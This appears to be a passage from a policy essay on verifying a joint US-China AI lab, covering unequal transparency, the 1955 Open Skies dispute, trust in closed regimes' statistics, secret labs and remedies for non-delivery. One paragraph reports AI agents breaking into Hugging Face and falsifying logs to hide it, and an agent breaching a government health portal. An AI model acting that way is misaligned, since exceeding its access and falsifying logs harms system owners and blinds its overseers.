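Partners in a joint lab plan to share many of their secrets, unlike arms-control partners, who want to reveal as little as possible. An inspector who reads the training log of a pledged model learns little that her government won't soon receive anyway. Checking that a contribution is authentic should therefore do little harm to its owner's security, at least once the owner has decided to share it.

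Checking completeness is different because the Verifier has to look at what the state is keeping. A hidden lab might share a building with a Chinese military computing centre or an American intelligence agency's servers, and inspectors could not search for the lab without learning about the centre or the servers. Pooling therefore weakens the trade-off only inside the project, and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere.

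Sharing models can also make cheating more tempting, because a secret lab that starts from the joint model is more likely to succeed. If its chance of success in the earlier example rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the detection chance that the monitor needs rises from 22 to 63 per cent. But a state that cheats would also lose access to future joint models. If that doubles the benefit of staying in the agreement, the required detection chance falls to 19 per cent. A joint project is therefore safer when it can still offer a state much more than the state has already taken from it.

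Only one state can arm in the model, but Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix that the main results hold when both can. They also assume that everyone learns when an effort to arm succeeds. This is more doubtful for AI, since a state could use a better AI model for months without announcing it. If no one but the monitor could expose the cheat, she would need a 30 per cent chance of detection in the original example instead of 22 per cent.

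AI poses a further problem for inspectors. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. They argue that states find it hardest to agree on limits when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. Frontier models seem to meet both conditions.

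The trade-off already affects much smaller agreements. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the new US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would last only if it protected sensitive information. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) expect mutual transparency on nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to be difficult to achieve in the near term.

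### Open Skies and the Soviet reply

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about applying equal rules to countries that were not equally open. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that each country give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and let the other photograph its territory from the air. He admitted that his government knew of no inspection method that could confirm with certainty that nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and presented the exchange as a first step that would make a surprise attack harder to prepare.

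The rules were identical, but the Soviet Union would have given up more secrecy. Anyone could buy detailed maps of the United States and read about its aircraft in trade magazines, while much of the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners. *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal, describes it as both a test of whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and an attempt to learn what the Soviet Union was hiding.

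Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, answered at the buffet that evening. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes him as polite, frank and "100 percent negative". He said that the exchange would do nothing for disarmament and would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He was largely right about what the flights would do. An accurate picture of Soviet bases would have been useful both to an American general planning an attack and to one who feared a Soviet attack.

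Soviet leaders were willing to accept some inspection. The premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed control posts at large ports and railway junctions, where foreign observers could watch for troop movements. He objected that Eisenhower's plan left out bases in other countries, of which the United States had far more. Eisenhower later offered to accept ground posts if the Soviet Union accepted flights. In December 1955 the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give both ideas priority, but Bulganin declined the flights again the following February.

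Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled in American Heritage that the refusal made his father's negotiating partners suspect the Soviet Union was hiding something very dangerous. In fact, it was partly hiding weakness. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the country in 1956, and their photographs helped show that it had far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force had feared.

Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. In *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, Dulles defended such flights by calling the Soviet Union a "closed society" in which ordinary intelligence methods were not wholly adequate. In *Summit Conference Statement*, Khrushchev (1960) complained that Eisenhower had confirmed the flights were a calculated American policy. Each government could so cite the other's behaviour as proof that it had been right in 1955.

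Satellites later gave both countries much of what Eisenhower had proposed, without anyone's consent. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, allowed observation flights over North America, Europe and Russia. The United States withdrew in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left the following year. Satellites are a much weaker substitute for inspections of AI labs than for observation flights.

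Beijing could repeat Khrushchev's objection today, and former US officials have given that objection some support. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that they defended AI safety talks because the talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say less.

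### Official figures from closed regimes

A partner will often have to rely on a state's own figures for its chips, staff and training runs. Research on economic statistics gives some idea of how far to trust closed regimes' figures. The economist Luis Martínez compared reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP) with growth in night-time light recorded by satellites in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, which would turn true growth of 4 per cent into a reported 5.4 per cent.

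The pattern persisted when Martínez controlled for many differences in wealth and economic structure that could otherwise have explained it. He also found it was stronger where governments had more reason to exaggerate, and in the parts of GDP for which statisticians depend most on government information. This makes manipulation a more likely explanation. Light is still a rough measure of growth, because satellites can't register all the growth in cities that are already very bright, and some industries expand without using more light.

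An average for autocracies may also be wrong for China. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night lights to estimate Chinese growth and concluded that official figures might have understated it. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song used tax records and estimated that growth between 2010 and 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year lower than Beijing reported. They traced the problem to local officials, who gain from meeting growth targets and reported false figures that national statisticians did not fully correct. Lab managers and provincial officials could mislead Beijing about chips in the same way, so an inaccurate Chinese inventory might not be deliberate deception by the national government.

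James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland measured whether governments publish figures at all. They recorded which of 240 economic indicators in the World Bank's database were missing for 125 countries between 1980 and 2010. They then estimated each country's transparency with the same kind of exam-scoring method that CAISI used for models, treating each indicator as a question that a government had answered or left blank. Democracies generally disclosed more than autocracies.

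Hollyer and colleagues' index doesn't measure whether the published figures are true, and a poor country may leave gaps because it can't afford the surveys. They also found that autocracies which disclosed more economic data faced a greater risk of mass protest. A closed regime may therefore have a reason for secrecy unrelated to cheating its partners, as Iraq's did.

Democracies falsify figures as well. Greece misreported its public finances to its European partners for years, even though it had a free press and European auditors, and those partners had a direct stake in the accuracy of the figures. Its 2009 deficit, which the government had forecast at 3.7 per cent of GDP, turned out to be more than 15 per cent. The research justifies somewhat more suspicion of an unsupported Chinese figure than of an American one, but it does not justify taking either on trust. It also provides little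 evidence about figures that inspectors can check, such as serial numbers and meter readings.

### The Chinese complaint about American labs

Chinese experts dispute the claim that China is the side with something to hide. In September 2026, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, complained that American labs are the opaque ones.

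On models, his complaint has merit, since several leading Chinese labs publish their weights and the top American labs keep theirs closed. Outsiders also have little warning of what happens inside American labs. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. CISS, a Tsinghua University research centre, notes that an openly available Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face incident.

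The complaint is weaker for companies and buildings, because outsiders can learn more from American permits, lawsuits and former employees than from their Chinese equivalents. China's latest AI safety guidance identifies dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators, but The Indian Express points out that it gives independent evaluators no legal right to ongoing access during training.

The United States and China each see best what the other's system exposes, and neither can see the other's classified work. An agreement that requires extra openness only from China would not cover the unreleased American models that worry Beijing most.

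### Whether the gap is fatal

Some people think no agreement could survive such unequal transparency. David Sacks's remark that "we can't verify" expresses this view. The fuller argument is that losing a lead in AI would be so harmful that a partner would need near-certainty of detecting violations, which no search of a closed country can provide. In an essay quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". Anyone who shares his fear should demand a very high chance of detection. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought even the modest results of September's summit might be close to the most the relationship could support.

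The risk from secret Chinese labs under an agreement should be compared with the risk without one, since China can already run such labs without facing inspectors or breaking any promise. An agreement makes a secret Chinese lab more dangerous to the United States only if it gives the lab something new, such as American weights and methods, or leads the United States to slow its own work. If the partners share only what they could tolerate a hidden lab obtaining, they don't need to be anywhere near certain that no such lab exists. The objection about unequal transparency is therefore much stronger against handing over the best current models than against building a joint data centre.

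A second group would offset the gap with extra obligations. The closed state could accept more visits, publish its power contracts, place more of its pledged chips in neutral countries and deliver its share of each stage first. These measures would work if the remaining doubt were small enough for the closed state to compensate its partner for it. In the earlier example, 20 visits to each country left suspicions of 16 per cent about the closed state and 10 per cent about the open one. If a hidden lab would cost its partner $3 billion, that difference is worth about $195 million, which the closed state could make up in chip-hours. It could not make up for the loss of a decisive military lead in this way.

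Beijing would be more likely to accept extra obligations if Washington took on some of its own. The American government is less able to guarantee that it will deliver what it pledges, so it could pay several years of funding in advance while China admitted more inspectors. Their duties would differ, but each would give the other the assurance it most lacked. This seems a better way to define equal terms than requiring identical rules, though both governments would have to explain to their own officials why the other side had escaped one of the burdens.

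Goldstein and Salib propose keeping the joint lab ahead of every other lab so that hidden labs matter less. They treat the spread of ideas between American and Chinese researchers as a benefit, since both sides can use each discovery. The argument is persuasive if a secret lab is isolated, because it would have to match the joint work of two countries' best researchers on its own.

### A secret lab that uses the joint lab's results

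A government could pass its secret lab every new model and method from the joint lab, while the secret lab shared none of its own discoveries. The secret lab would then never fall behind the joint lab, and its lead would be whatever it had discovered that the joint lab hadn't.

The table gives estimates of that lead after one year, in months of the joint lab's progress. In one column, progress is proportional to a lab's research capacity. In the other, it rises with the square root of capacity, because researchers working in parallel often repeat one another's work.

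| Secret lab's capacity compared with the joint lab's | Lead if progress is proportional | Lead if progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 week | 1.7 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 3.8 months |
| 30% | 3.6 months | 6.6 months |

Both columns probably overstate the lead, because the joint lab would make many of the same discoveries within the year. A secret lab might also have too few chips to apply what it learned to a full-sized model. Even so, a joint lab that stays ahead of every independent rival could fall slightly behind one that copies it.

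A lead of one to four months would be smaller than the eight months by which CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to trail the American frontier in 2026, and that gap did not give the United States unassailable dominance. But if AI comes to do most AI research, several months might bring as much progress as several years do now. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore weakest when progress is too fast for the joint lab to catch up, which is also when a race would be most frightening.

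The joint lab's lead also depends on how much each state keeps at home. In the specimen declaration, the democracy contributes 100,000 chips and keeps 1.9 million. Its private labs could overtake the joint lab without hiding anything or breaching the deal. Goldstein and Salib's plan would work only if both countries pooled most of their frontier compute and researchers, or accepted a ban on outside training like the one Forethought proposes. Keeping the joint weights at a neutral site would also slow a secret lab, but it wouldn't stop researchers from taking new methods home.

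### Concealment compared with non-delivery

People who worry about China usually fear that it will hide something, while those who worry about the United States usually fear that it won't deliver what it pledged. In the earlier examples, the chance of a hidden lab after a clean search was 18 per cent, and the chance of a break in American funding over five years was 41 per cent, more than twice as high.

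An interruption would usually do less damage than a hidden lab. Suppose the partners exchange $3 billion of chips in ten equal stages, and an interruption loses them one stage's chips, worth $300 million. If the chance of an interruption is 41 per cent, the expected loss is $123 million. An 18 per cent chance of a hidden lab would be worse than that if the lab would cost the other partner more than about $680 million. A government that believed AI would decide the balance of military power would put the cost far higher. These probabilities are invented, but a partner might reasonably fear a hidden lab more than an interruption for this reason, even if a hidden lab is less likely.

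The two failures also differ in how soon a partner finds out. The project's engineers would notice missing chips or researchers within days, whereas a hidden lab could go undetected for years while benefiting from the project. Remedies that work well for one failure therefore often do little about the other.

| Remedy | Against concealment | Against non-delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange in stages | Limits what a hidden lab receives early on, but doesn't reveal it | Strong for money and chips, weak for weights |
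| Money paid in advance, backed by a statute | None | Strong |
| Bonds and escrow | Useful only if someone finds the lab | Strong for money and chips |
| A list of everything a state is keeping | Strong, because any unlisted site is a breach | Slight |
| Chip tracking, informants and challenge inspections | The main protection, but weaker in a closed state | Slight, because the shortfall is already visible |
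| Withholding the next joint model | Useful only if someone finds the lab | Strong while the project stays ahead |
| A joint lab much larger than anything outside it | Limits the secret lab's lead | Makes leaving more costly, but also makes each missing contribution matter more |

Either state could fail in either way, so the partners should apply both sets of remedies to both. There should be more inspections where less information is public, and more money in advance where delivery depends on yearly votes.

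If China refuses the extra inspections, or Congress refuses to pay in advance, the partners could still pool money and chips in stages. They should not hand over their best current weights and methods, which they could not take back if they later found a hidden lab.
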